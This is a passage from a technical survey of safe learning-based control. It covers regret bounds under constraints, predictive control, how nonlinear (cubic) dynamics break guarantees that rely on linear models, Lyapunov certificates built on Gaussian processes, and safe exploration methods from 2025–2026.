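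The algorithm begins with √T steps of exploration under a known safe controller, then checks how large the disturbances are relative to the limits. If they are small, it uses the certainty-equivalent controller and corrects the input in the rare steps where a limit is at risk. If they are large, it corrects the input so often that the model error falls as 1/√t, fast enough to offset the greater regret from each error. The designer must know the distribution of the disturbances, a set that contains the true parameters, and an initial controller that respects the limits with some room for noise. In higher dimensions, the inputs may be unable to bring the state back in a single step, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether √T regret is possible there for every disturbance distribution.

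*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieves √T regret in any number of dimensions for chance constraints and Gaussian disturbances. Its learner chooses a target joint covariance of state and input by solving Cohen and colleagues' optimistic semidefinite program with the chance constraints added. The resulting policy has a low predicted cost but may be unsafe.

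The learner then scales the optimistic policy back until it can verify that the policy is safe. It does so by mixing two covariances,

Σ = φΣ_opt + (1 − φ)Σ_safe,

where Σ_safe is the estimated covariance under a known safe policy. It picks the largest φ between 0 and 1 at which the predicted variance, plus a penalty for uncertainty in the model, stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.66, the optimistic policy has a predicted variance of 1.60 with a penalty of 0.30, and the safe policy has 1.04 with a penalty of 0.05. The largest safe φ is then 0.70. When more data have reduced the penalties to 0.10 and 0.02, φ rises to 0.94.

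A mixture of two covariances corresponds to a linear controller with added random input. For the running example, an equal mixture of the covariances for k = 1 and k = 0.5 gives a gain of 0.67 and a random input with variance 0.085. The learner moves towards each new target slowly, so that the actual covariance stays close to the planned one at every step. It also leaves the most recent data out of its estimates. This keeps the state Gaussian given the earlier history, which the chance-constraint formula requires.

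All of this depends on a strictly safe starting policy, one that is stable and satisfies every chance constraint even with each limit tightened by a fixed amount. If the starting policy only just met a limit, the penalty for uncertainty would push it over, and no mixture would pass the test. The constants in the regret bound grow as this margin shrinks. The bound applies only to runs longer than a minimum that depends on the system.

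| | Dimensions | Disturbances | Type of limit | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | any | bounded | hard | best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | one state, one input | sub-Gaussian, known distribution | on the expected next state | best truncated linear controller | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | any | Gaussian | chance constraints | best linear controller under the same constraints | √T |

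The regret rates omit logarithmic factors. None of the three results gives √T regret for hard limits in many dimensions. Hutchinson and colleagues note that parts of their analysis do not directly apply to hard limits.

### Predictive control and safe experiments

Industrial engineers usually enforce limits with model predictive control. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. *Provably safe and robust learning-based model predictive control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) gives such a controller two models. One is a fixed linear model with a bound on its error, and the planned inputs must keep this model within tightened limits. The other is a statistical model that the controller updates from data and uses to predict performance. A poor learned model can therefore waste energy, but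 it cannot cause a violation as long as the error bound on the fixed model holds. However, the margins don't shrink as the learned model improves unless the designer also updates the fixed model and its bound.

Another approach is to plan each experiment so that it is safe. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that can choose the state from which each short experiment starts. A starting state is allowed only if every system that fits the data so far would keep the next state inside the safe region. For linear systems and one-step experiments, linear programming finds such states, and the procedure either identifies the system or proves that safe identification is impossible. For example, if x(t+1) = ax(t) without disturbances, a lies between 0.5 and 1.3, and the state limit is 1.5, then any start up to 1.15 is safe.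 A single transition from a nonzero start reveals a. The method suits equipment that an operator can reset to a chosen state, which is rarely possible for a plant in continuous operation.

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) considers data-centre cooling at Google. Its method starts from one cooling action known to be safe and computes how far the learner can move away from it, given the current bound on the model error. The safe region grows as the estimates improve. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and assumes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and the experiments used a simplified model of a data centre. Dean and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only a finite time and that the method requires nonconvex optimisation.

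*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the live application. The system learned a linear model of temperatures and airflow on a server floor from a few hours of random changes to the cooling equipment, restricted to a range of settings considered safe. A predictive controller using this model then regulated the floor safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. This result was observed in operation, without a proof that temperatures would stay within their limits for every plausible model. The restricted range of settings provided the protection during exploration, and it relied on prior knowledge of the plant.

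## Which steps of the guarantee depend on linear dynamics

The method for linear systems estimates the dynamics, designs for the worst case and adds noise. Each of these steps uses linearity to draw conclusions about states that the learner has not visited. A small change to the running example shows what happens without it. Suppose the true system is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.1x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t),

but the learner assumes linear dynamics and uses u = −x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.1x(t)³ + w(t). The table shows one step without disturbances.

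| State x | Extra term 0.1x³ | Next state, linear system | Next state, cubic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

A state that starts at √8, or about 2.83, stays there. From 2.7, the state moves to 2.5, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.49, then continues towards zero. From 3, it moves to 3.3, 4.3, 8.5, 64 and then about 26,000.

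### The same parameters govern every state

In a linear system, a bound on the errors in the estimates of A and B also bounds the prediction error at every state, in proportion to the size of the state and input. This is why Dean and colleagues expect LQR to be easy to explore.

In the cubic system, data from near the origin contain little information about the term that causes the divergence. With disturbances of variance 1, a learner that repeatedly starts the system at 0.5 needs about 25,600 transitions before the 0.0125 added by that term amounts to two standard errors, even if it already knows a and b. At x = 3 a single transition would probably reveal the term, but the state is already beyond the boundary there.

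Collecting more data near the origin does not solve the problem. From starts at ±0.5, the least-squares estimate of a converges to 1.225, and the uncertainty interval narrows around that value. At x = 3, however, the system behaves as if a were 2.1. A gain that is robust for the whole interval is not guaranteed to be safe there, because the interval does not contain 2.1.

*Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (Xin, She and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well a learner can estimate the linear part of a nonlinear system from N one-step experiments, each starting at a distance q from the origin. The error bound has a noise part proportional to 1/(q√N) and a nonlinearity part that grows with q. In the cubic example with 10,000 experiments, starts at ±0.5 give a standard error of 0.02 and a bias of 0.025 in a. Starts at ±0.25 reduce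 the bias to 0.006 but double the standard error. A linear system has no nonlinearity error, so the learner could start at ±10 and get a standard error of 0.001. With the best q, the error bound for nonlinear systems falls as N^(−1/4) in the worst case, compared with N^(−1/2) for linear ones, so halving it can take sixteen times as much data instead of four.

Xin and colleagues limit each experiment to one step so that disturbances cannot carry the state far from the origin. A learner with a single run cannot do this. If the state under u = −x + η is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, least squares estimates a as about 1.2 + 0.3s², which is 1.275 for s = 0.5 and 1.5 for s = 1. Their simulations also indicate that random inputs on a single run can be insufficient even when the system is only mildly nonlinear. Even a perfect estimate of the linear part would not reveal the boundary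 at 2.83.

### Achievable responses form an affine set

The robust design problem is convex because the system responses satisfy affine equations. Ho (2020), in *A System Level Approach to Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, extended this description to nonlinear dynamics x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t). The responses Ψx and Ψu are now functions that give the state and input for any sequence of disturbances. Some causal controller achieves them exactly when

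Ψx(t+1) = f(Ψx(t), Ψu(t)) + w(t)

for every sequence of disturbances. As in the linear case, the responses determine the controller. But when f is nonlinear, the average of two solutions is generally not a solution.

Suppose a disturbance has moved the state of the cubic system to 2. One controller applies inputs of −2 and then −1.2, which lead to states of 1.2 and 0.41. Another applies −3.2 and then 0, and the state goes to 0 and stays there. Averaged across the two controllers at each step, the inputs are −2.6 and −0.6, and the states are 0.6 and 0.21. When the learner applies the average inputs, the states are 0.6 and 0.14.

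Losing convexity makes it harder to find a good controller but does not make a verified controller unsafe. An optimiser may stop at a poor solution, or find none even when one exists. For some classes of systems, designers can construct solutions directly. *Nonlinear System Level Synthesis for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2022) uses Ho's condition to build responses with finite memory for polynomial dynamics. In the cubic example, u = −1.2x − 0.1x³ cancels everything except the latest disturbance. But this requires accurate knowledge of the cubic term. If the learner estimates its coefficient as 0.08 instead of 0.1, a term of 0.02x³ remains and the state diverges if it starts beyond about 7.1.

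### The effects of noise and disturbances add up

In a linear loop, the state is the sum of the effects of the initial state, the disturbances and the exploration noise. Dean and colleagues can therefore treat the noise in their regret proof as an added cost that does not affect stability.

In the cubic system, the effect of a disturbance depends on the current state. If the system starts at rest, a disturbance of 1 leaves a deviation of 0.3 one step later, a disturbance of 2 leaves 1.2, and a disturbance of 3 makes the state diverge.

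Suppose the disturbance and exploration noise together never exceed d in size. The state is guaranteed to stay within a limit r only if 0.2r + 0.1r³ + d is at most r. Such an r exists only when d is at most 0.87, and at that maximum r is 1.63. If disturbances can reach 0.5, the learner may therefore add noise of up to 0.37. In the linear system with the same disturbances, it could add noise of up to 10 and the state would still stay within about 13.1.

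With Gaussian disturbances, no amount of exploration noise is safe. If the disturbances have variance 1, the next state has at least a 0.47% chance of lying outside ±2.83, whatever the current state, so the chance of at least one crossing in a thousand steps is above 99%. A later disturbance may push the state back, but eventually the state will go too far to return. Adding exploration noise of variance 1 raises the minimum chance per step to 4.6%.

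### Stability near the origin is stability everywhere

A gain that stabilises a linear system brings it back toward the origin from any finite state. Under u = −x, a deviation of 1,000 in the linear example falls below 1 in five steps. Regret proofs can therefore assume that an early mistake adds only a finite amount to regret. Chen and Hazan's algorithm relies on this recovery after its very large test inputs.

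In the cubic system, a linear gain k between 0.2 and 2.2 still stabilises the origin, but only for initial states less than √(10(k − 0.2)) from it. This limit is 2.83 for k = 1 and never exceeds 4.47. Gaussian disturbances eventually push the state past the limit, so every fixed linear gain has an infinite long-run average cost, and regret measured against the best linear controller is therefore meaningless.

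A nonlinear controller could still bring the state back if the learner knows the cubic term and has a strong enough actuator. Cancelling the dynamics requires an input of 18.5 at x = 5 and 112 at x = 10.

### One number bounds the effect of the model error

For a linear system, the error in predicting the next state grows at most in proportion to the size of the state and input. A single bound on this ratio therefore holds for trajectories of any size, as the small-gain condition requires.

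If the learner's model has a = 1.2 and b = 1, the error in the cubic system is 0.1x³. The ratio of this error to x is 0.1x², which is 0.025 at x = 0.5, 0.4 at x = 2 and 0.9 at x = 3. For k = 1, the small-gain condition requires a ratio below 0.8. The ratio reaches 0.8 at x = 2.83, which is also where the state stops returning, so the condition is accurate inside that boundary. But before using the condition, the designer has to show that the state stays inside the boundary, which is what the condition was meant to establish.

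As with the learned neural-network policies, a bounded ratio is enough even if the error is nonlinear. The condition would cover an extra term of 0.5 sin x, which is never larger in magnitude than half of x. Ho proves a similar result for nonlinear designs. If the planned responses satisfy the dynamics only approximately, the loop is still stable as long as the remaining error has a gain below one. The theorem also requires a limit on how fast the dynamics change with the state. The cubic system violates this requirement because its slope, 1.2 + 0.3x², grows without bound.

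### Assumptions that are separate from linearity

Dean and colleagues assume that the learner observes the state exactly, but their design method remains convex without this assumption. *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016) shows that the achievable responses of a linear system also form an affine set when the controller has only noisy measurements. The review *System Level Synthesis* (2019) shows how to construct a controller from any response in this set.

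The assumption that the dynamics are fixed is separate from linearity. Over a finite horizon, the responses still form an affine set if the matrices A and B change with time in a known way. *Mode-Prefix-Based Control of Switched Linear Systems with Applications to Fault Tolerance* (2025) uses this property to control systems that switch between linear modes. Estimation is harder when measurements contain errors, which bias ordinary least squares, and when the dynamics change, because data from before the change can be misleading afterwards.

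The type of noise matters in linear systems too, but less. Gaussian disturbances make hard limits impossible, which is why Hutchinson and colleagues use chance constraints, but a stable linear loop remains stable under them. In the cubic system, the type of noise determines whether the loop is stable. If disturbances stay below 0.87 and the state starts near zero, u = −x keeps the state bounded forever. Under Gaussian disturbances the state eventually escapes, though with small variance this may take longer than the plant will run.

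### Saturation and contact

Every actuator has a maximum output, and it saturates, delivering only that maximum, when the controller commands more. The next state is still linear in the state and the input actually applied, so saturation does not complicate estimation. But it creates states from which the system cannot recover without a lucky disturbance, such as those beyond 5 in the running example with inputs limited to ±1. Gaussian disturbances will eventually push the state past that point permanently, whatever the controller does.

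Guarantees for learning with limited inputs and unbounded disturbances therefore exclude such systems. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Stochastic Linear Systems with Input Constraints* (2022) assumes a system that is at worst marginally stable, which for one state variable means |a| is at most 1. *Stability Bounds for Learning-Based Adaptive Control of Discrete-Time Multi-Dimensional Stochastic Linear Systems* (Siriya, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) assumes the norm of A is at most 1. Its learner computes a certainty-equivalent input, cuts it off at a level D and adds noise of at most C, where D + C is the actuator's maximum. Because the learner applies the cut-off after the gain, even a very poor estimate cannot produce too large an input. The state stays bounded with high probability if the data are informative enough and D is large compared with the disturbances and the noise.

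For the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with disturbances of variance 1 and exploration noise of ±0.5, the condition requires D above 1.52 and an actuator maximum above 2.02. Without exploration noise, a maximum just above 1.02 would be enough. The noise therefore adds 1.0 to the required maximum, half for the noise itself and half to counteract its effect on the state.

Contact between solid objects violates linearity more severely. A robot finger has no effect on a box until they touch, and then it can push the box but not pull it. Data from before contact contain no information about how the box will respond. If a linear controller commands a pull, the finger moves away from the box. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) explains that a linear model built from the gradient at one point quickly becomes invalid. Treating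 every combination of contacts separately is rarely practical, because ten possible contacts, each open or closed, allow 1,024 combinations and about 10¹⁵ sequences over five steps.

Planners can instead smooth the dynamics by averaging them over small random changes. In the smoothed model, the finger exerts a force on the box from a short distance, and a single linear model covers several neighbouring contact states. In *Is Linear Feedback on Smoothed Dynamics Sufficient for Stabilizing Contact-Rich Plans?*, Shirai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested linear feedback based on such models on a two-armed robot, using more than 300 trajectories. They concluded that LQR seems insufficient to stabilise contact-rich plans.

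### When feedback keeps a linear model adequate

Most physical systems are nonlinear, but engineers often control them successfully with linear models. The usual explanation is that good feedback keeps a system close to its operating point, where a linear model is accurate. *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data* (2020) supports this for a smooth system near a known equilibrium. There, the nonlinear remainder acts as a disturbance on the linear model, and a gain that stabilises the linear model also stabilises the equilibrium. Rough linear models can also work over a wide range. In Ho's simulations, a controller built from them swung up a pole on a cart despite an initial error of 45 degrees.

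Neither result bounds how far from the equilibrium a particular learner may go. For that, the designer has to find a region the state cannot leave. A lemma by Ho gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that, as long as signals stay below a size ρ, the loop returns at most a fraction γ < 1 of their size. If the initial deviation and all later disturbances, including exploration noise, are smaller than (1 − γ)ρ, the state stays below ρ. In the cubic example, ρ = 1.63 gives γ = 0.47 and a disturbance limit of 0.87, which matches the direct calculation above.

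If disturbances are at most 0.5 and the system starts at rest, the linear model is adequate: the state stays within 0.66, close to the predicted 0.625. Exploration makes the model less accurate. With exploration noise of 0.37, the state can reach about 1.6, compared with a prediction of 1.09, and with slightly more noise the state has no bound.

The designer also needs a bound on the nonlinear term throughout the region, including the parts without data. If the term is known to be cubic but its coefficient could be as high as 0.2, the largest safe noise falls from 0.37 to 0.11, and if the coefficient could be 0.3, there is almost no room for exploration. In this cubic case, the learner can estimate the coefficient from nearby data and increase the noise as the estimate improves. If nothing is known about the form of the term, data from within ±0.66 cannot rule out an abrupt change at 1.

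Low regret does not require linear dynamics if stability can be proved another way. In *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020) study a known nonlinear system with an unknown disturbance that the inputs can cancel. They prove that certainty-equivalent control has an expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a controller that knows the disturbance. A delay of k steps in the input multiplies the bound by k. For stability, the proof relies on Lyapunov functions, which decrease along the system's trajectories, and on contraction, which means that neighbouring trajectories approach each other.

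## Nonlinear dynamics with learned error bounds

In the cubic example, a linear model was adequate inside a region as long as the designer could bound the nonlinear term there. A learning algorithm can help bound this term. In 2015 Berkenkamp and Schoellig proposed designing the controller with a linear model and learning a bound on the remainder from data.

To see how this can work, write the cubic system as x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + g(x(t)). The learner does not know that g(x) = 0.1x³, and there are no disturbances for the moment. Under u = −x the next state is 0.2x + g(x). Suppose the designer knows that this loop is safe within ±0.5 and that the slope of g is at most 2.4 within ±2.83. The learner measures g throughout the safe region, up to the edge at m = 0.5. At a state x slightly further out, g(x) can be at most g(m) + 2.4(x − m), so the state is sure to move inwards if

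0.2x + g(m) + 2.4(x − m) < x.

This holds for x up to 0.74. The learner can now measure g over this range and repeat the calculation, which moves the edge to 1.09. Further rounds move it to 1.55, 2.09, 2.57, 2.79 and 2.83, the true boundary.

If the designer cautiously sets the slope limit at 24, the region still grows to the same boundary but takes about a hundred rounds instead of seven. A limit that is too low is dangerous. With a limit of 1, the edge moves to 2.44 and then to 4.9, although every start beyond 2.83 diverges. The measurements up to 2.44 would contradict the limit by then, but the learner would notice only if it checked for this.

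### Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

Real measurements are noisy, and most systems have several state variables. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) handles both with a statistical model of the dynamics and a function that certifies stability.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), gives the covariance between the values at z and z′. After n noisy measurements y, the mean and variance at a new point z are

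μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(z),

where K holds the covariances among the measured points, k(z) holds those between z and the measured points, and σ² is the noise variance. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and one exact measurement, g(1) = 0.1, the model predicts 0.09 at x = 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At x = 3 the standard deviation is 0.99, almost as large as before any data.

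The kernel encodes much of the prior knowledge. The kernel x³x′³ allows only multiples of x³, so a single exact measurement at 0.5 determines g everywhere. The smoother kernel above allows far more functions, so a measurement constrains g only weakly at distant states.

For a safety proof, the true dynamics must lie within β_n standard deviations of the mean at every state and input at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a known result for this, with

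β_n = B + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ bounds the measurement noise, and γ_n measures how much n measurements can reveal about the function. B bounds the norm of the unknown part of the dynamics, which grows with that part's size and its roughness relative to the kernel. The designer has to supply B. Data from inside the safe region can show that B is too small but cannot prove that it is large enough.

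The certificate is a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. If v decreases in one step from every nonzero state in the set where v(x) ≤ c, then every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the origin, so the set is a region of attraction. In the cubic example, v(x) = x² decreases from a nonzero state under u = −x exactly when |x| is below 2.83.

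The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate for v. Another is the expected future cost of a policy, if the cost is positive everywhere except at the origin.

### Checking the certificate on a grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues cannot test infinitely many states, so they test a grid and use slope limits to cover the gaps. Let every state lie within distance τ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. Let L_v, L_f and L_π be the slope limits of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. At each grid point in the region, the largest plausible value of v after one step must be less than

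v(x) − Lτ, where L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

For the cubic system within ±2, L_v = 4, L_f = 2.4 and L_π = 1, so L = 23.2. Even with a perfect model, passing the test at x = 0.5 requires a grid with τ of about 0.01, and at x = 0.1 it requires 0.0004. No grid is fine enough at the origin, because v is zero there. The proof therefore requires an initial policy already known to be safe in a small region around the origin.

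The number of grid points grows very fast with the dimension. The table assumes τ = 0.01, a range of 4 for every state variable and a computer that tests a billion points per second.

| State variables | Points per axis | Points in total | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 400 | 160,000 | under a millisecond |
| 3 | 600 | 216 million | 0.2 seconds |
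| 4 | 800 | 410 billion | 7 minutes |
| 6 | 1,200 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 95 years |

The check does not have to run in real time, since the learner can keep using the last certified policy until the check finishes. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary, but they did not test one.

### Growing the certified region

The learner looks for the policy that passes the test on the largest set v(x) ≤ c, then collects data inside that set. An exploratory input may increase v as long as the next state stays inside the set, where the certified policy can take over again. Suppose the learner has certified the interval from −2 to 2 in the cubic example and the state is 1. The next state is 1.3 + u, so with an exact model the learner could try any input from −3.3 to 0.7. If the prediction may be off by 0.3, it could only try inputs from −3.0 to 0.4. Among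 the permitted pairs of state and input, the learner measures the one with the widest confidence interval.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no measurement takes the system outside it. After finitely many measurements, the learner has also explored at least as much as an idealised learner that knows the next value of v to within ε throughout its safe set. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of safe state-input pairs on the grid, so dimension affects how much data the method needs as well as how much computation.

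The dynamics in this analysis are deterministic, and only the measurements are noisy. The learner can also choose the state at which it takes the next measurement, which could require resetting a physical system before every step.

Finding the best policy for this scheme is intractable, so the practical version improves the policy by gradient descent and then finds the largest region that passes the test. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee. If an update shrinks the region, the learner can go back to the previous policy.

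Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The learner's initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, control had improved, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the researchers set β_n to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this setting, the confidence interval holds with high probability at each state separately, which is weaker than the theorem's requirement that it hold at all states together.

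### How far exploration can go

A better model allows a larger certified region, which in turn provides data to improve the model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this process stops. Their uncertain model assigns each state-input pair a set of possible next states that contains the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-input pairs that respect the limits and whose possible next states all lead back into the zone.

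They prove that the largest feasible zone cannot grow unless the model becomes more precise somewhere outside it. All the data come from inside the zone, so learning about the outside requires some continuity assumption. Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and removing every transition that contradicts the data or the slope limit. The zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less precise, and with finitely many states and inputs the process ends at an equilibrium.

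The equilibrium can exclude states that are safe. Suppose the learner in the cubic example keeps u = −x, has certified ±1 and can take measurements only at multiples of 0.5. At x = 1.5, the slope limit of 2.4 allows a next state of up to 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.6, which is further out than 1.5. The learner has to stop at 1, although the true next state from 1.5 is only 0.64.

Deciding exactly which transitions to remove is also hard. A transition may stay only if it belongs to some complete model that respects the slope limit everywhere, and Yang and colleagues show that checking this is equivalent to the NP-hard clique problem. Their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that removes only transitions certain to be wrong, which makes the learner more cautious. On classic control tasks, the algorithm reached equilibrium within a few iterations without violating a constraint. The method assumes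 deterministic dynamics and a learner that can start from any state.

### Predictive control with a backup plan

Predictive control checks each plan for safety instead of certifying a whole region in advance. As in the linear case, the controller plans a few steps ahead and then replans, but now it predicts a set of possible states at each step. The plan must keep every set within the limits and end in a region known to be safe. If the controller finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one as a backup. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach.

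Suppose we know that the nonlinear term in the cubic example is cx³ with c between 0.05 and 0.15, that disturbances are at most 0.1 and that the state must stay within ±3. The known safe region is ±1. The backup policy u = −1.2x − 0.1x³ cancels the predicted next state and leaves an error of at most 0.05|x|³ + 0.1. It therefore returns the state to the safe region in one step from anywhere within ±2.62.

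At x = 2, the next state is uncertain by ±0.5. The learner can aim for any next state between −2.12 and 2.12 and still be sure the backup will work afterwards. Once data have narrowed c to between 0.08 and 0.12, the backup works from anywhere within the limits, and the learner can aim as far as ±2.74.

Longer plans are harder because errors accumulate. If each step adds an error of up to e and the loop multiplies existing errors by up to L, the error after h steps can reach e(1 + L + … + L^(h−1)). For e = 0.1 and ten steps, this is 0.2 if L = 0.5 but 2.6 if L = 1.2. The controller therefore has to plan with feedback that reduces errors during execution, instead of fixing all inputs in advance.

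These methods keep the system safe, but most do not guarantee that the learner will learn enough to perform well. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds such a guarantee for a single run without resets. The learner considers only policies that are safe and end in the safe region under every plausible model. Among these, it picks one that would reach a poorly known state under at least one plausible model.

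The true system may never reach that state, but the learner gains information anyway. If the run stays close to the plan, it passes near the poorly known state. If it departs from the plan by more than small model errors and noise can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the data reveal where. To make sure of this, the planned state must have an uncertainty of at least

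ε_d = ε_c + L_w(1 + L + … + L^(H−1))(ε_c + η),

where ε_c is the uncertainty above which a measurement counts as informative, η bounds the noise, H is the length of the plan and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes with the state. With ε_c = 0.05, L_w = 1, no noise and ten steps, ε_d is 0.15 for L = 0.5 and 1.35 for L = 1.2. In a loop that amplifies errors, the learner can thus run out of plans that qualify while large uncertainties remain.

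With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every step and exploration ends after finitely many rounds. A second algorithm explores only where doing so could improve performance, and it replans after new measurements without first returning to the safe region. It ends with a policy close to the best one that starts in the safe region and returns there within the planning horizon. The comparison excludes policies that the learner could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

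The designer must know bounds on the noise and on the norm of the dynamics, and supply an initial safe region. Inside that region, the learner must be able to steer from any state to any other under every plausible model. The performance result also requires fairly accurate knowledge of the dynamics in that region.

Prajapat and colleagues tested the second algorithm on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated racing car with four. The algorithm's regret was about a tenth of that of a learner that explored first and optimised later. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. The implementation samples a finite number of plausible models and plans for all of them together, which avoids the need for a grid.

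### Learning without a model to start from

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts with no model of the dynamics, which run in continuous time with random disturbances. The learner chooses among control rules described by a few parameters. It needs at least one rule known to be safe and to end where an operator can reset the system. It runs each chosen rule many times, estimates how likely the state is to be safe at each moment, and uses smoothness to extend these estimates to similar rules.

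The guarantee is a chance constraint that allows a failure probability of up to ε at each moment. For a sufficiently smooth system, the bound on the data needed to reach an error of order η is about η⁻³ rules with η⁻⁹ runs each, so halving the error multiplies the bound on total runs by about 4,000.

In a simulation of an object moving in the plane, Brogat-Motte and colleagues let the learner choose 1,000 rules. The mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 with a permitted failure probability of 0.1, and 0.002 without any constraint. An error of 0.70 is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1, but it is an average over the whole family of rules, most of which were unlike any the cautious learner tried. Kernel estimates of this kind fall towards zero away from the data, so the learner probably treated many safe rules as unsafe.

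### Limits on expected cost

Two methods from 2026 scale to larger problems by requiring only that the expected cost of unsafe events in each episode stay within a budget d. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy may crash in one episode out of a hundred on average.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a conservative policy from a simulator or old data. Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes this action and then follows the conservative policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action; otherwise, it uses the conservative policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it would accept an action with an estimated future cost of 5 and reject one with 7. Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so the estimate uses the average model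 and adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain.

The learner trains its new policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would have to step in. The new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from there. This encourages safe behaviour that earns more reward. Over N episodes, the regret is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. This bound guarantees that the average regret vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which rules out very rough dynamics.

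The proof also requires the conservative policy's expected safety cost from every state to be no higher than the best permitted policy's. This is a strong assumption about states that may be missing from both the simulator and the old data.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty penalty with sampled models. The learner draws M models from a Gaussian process and looks for a policy that meets a slightly tightened budget in all of them. If at least one sample is close enough to the truth, the policy is safe in reality. For n state variables, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

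M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where B again bounds the norm of the unknown dynamics and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 5%, one state variable needs 444 samples and four need about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

The table compares the five methods from 2025 and 2026.

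| | Starting knowledge | Guarantee during learning | Resets | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues | safe region, bounds on noise and dynamics | limits hold at every step | no | simulated drone and car |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | one safe rule that allows a reset, smoothness | probability of being safe at each moment | yes | simulated motion in a plane |
| Wendl and colleagues | conservative policy, bounds on dynamics | expected cost per episode | yes | simulated benchmarks, real race car |
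| Yang and colleagues | model that contains the truth, slope limit | limits hold at every step | yes | classic control tasks |
| Vignola and colleagues | prior model, policy safe for all of it | expected cost per episode | yes | simulated benchmarks, real robot |

### Neural policies and neural models

As in Jin and Lavaei's method, the policy can be a neural network without weakening the proof if the network's slope is limited. The grid test in the pendulum experiment would have rejected an unsafe network no matter how the learner had trained it.

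Every guarantee above assumes that the true system lies within the model's error bounds. For large problems, Wendl and colleagues model the dynamics with several neural networks trained on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty, but no theorem ensures that the truth lies within that spread. Suppose five networks are trained on data from the cubic system only within ±0.5, and all continue the nearly straight line they fit there. At x = 3 without input, they would all predict a next state of about 3.7, while the true one is 6.3.

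The neural version of Wendl and colleagues' method nevertheless stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the conservative policy, and when controlling a cart and pole from camera images. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires, it roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout learning, in five repetitions. Safety was defined in terms of expected cost, and the simulated costs were usually averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

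## Worst-case planning with uncertain transition probabilities

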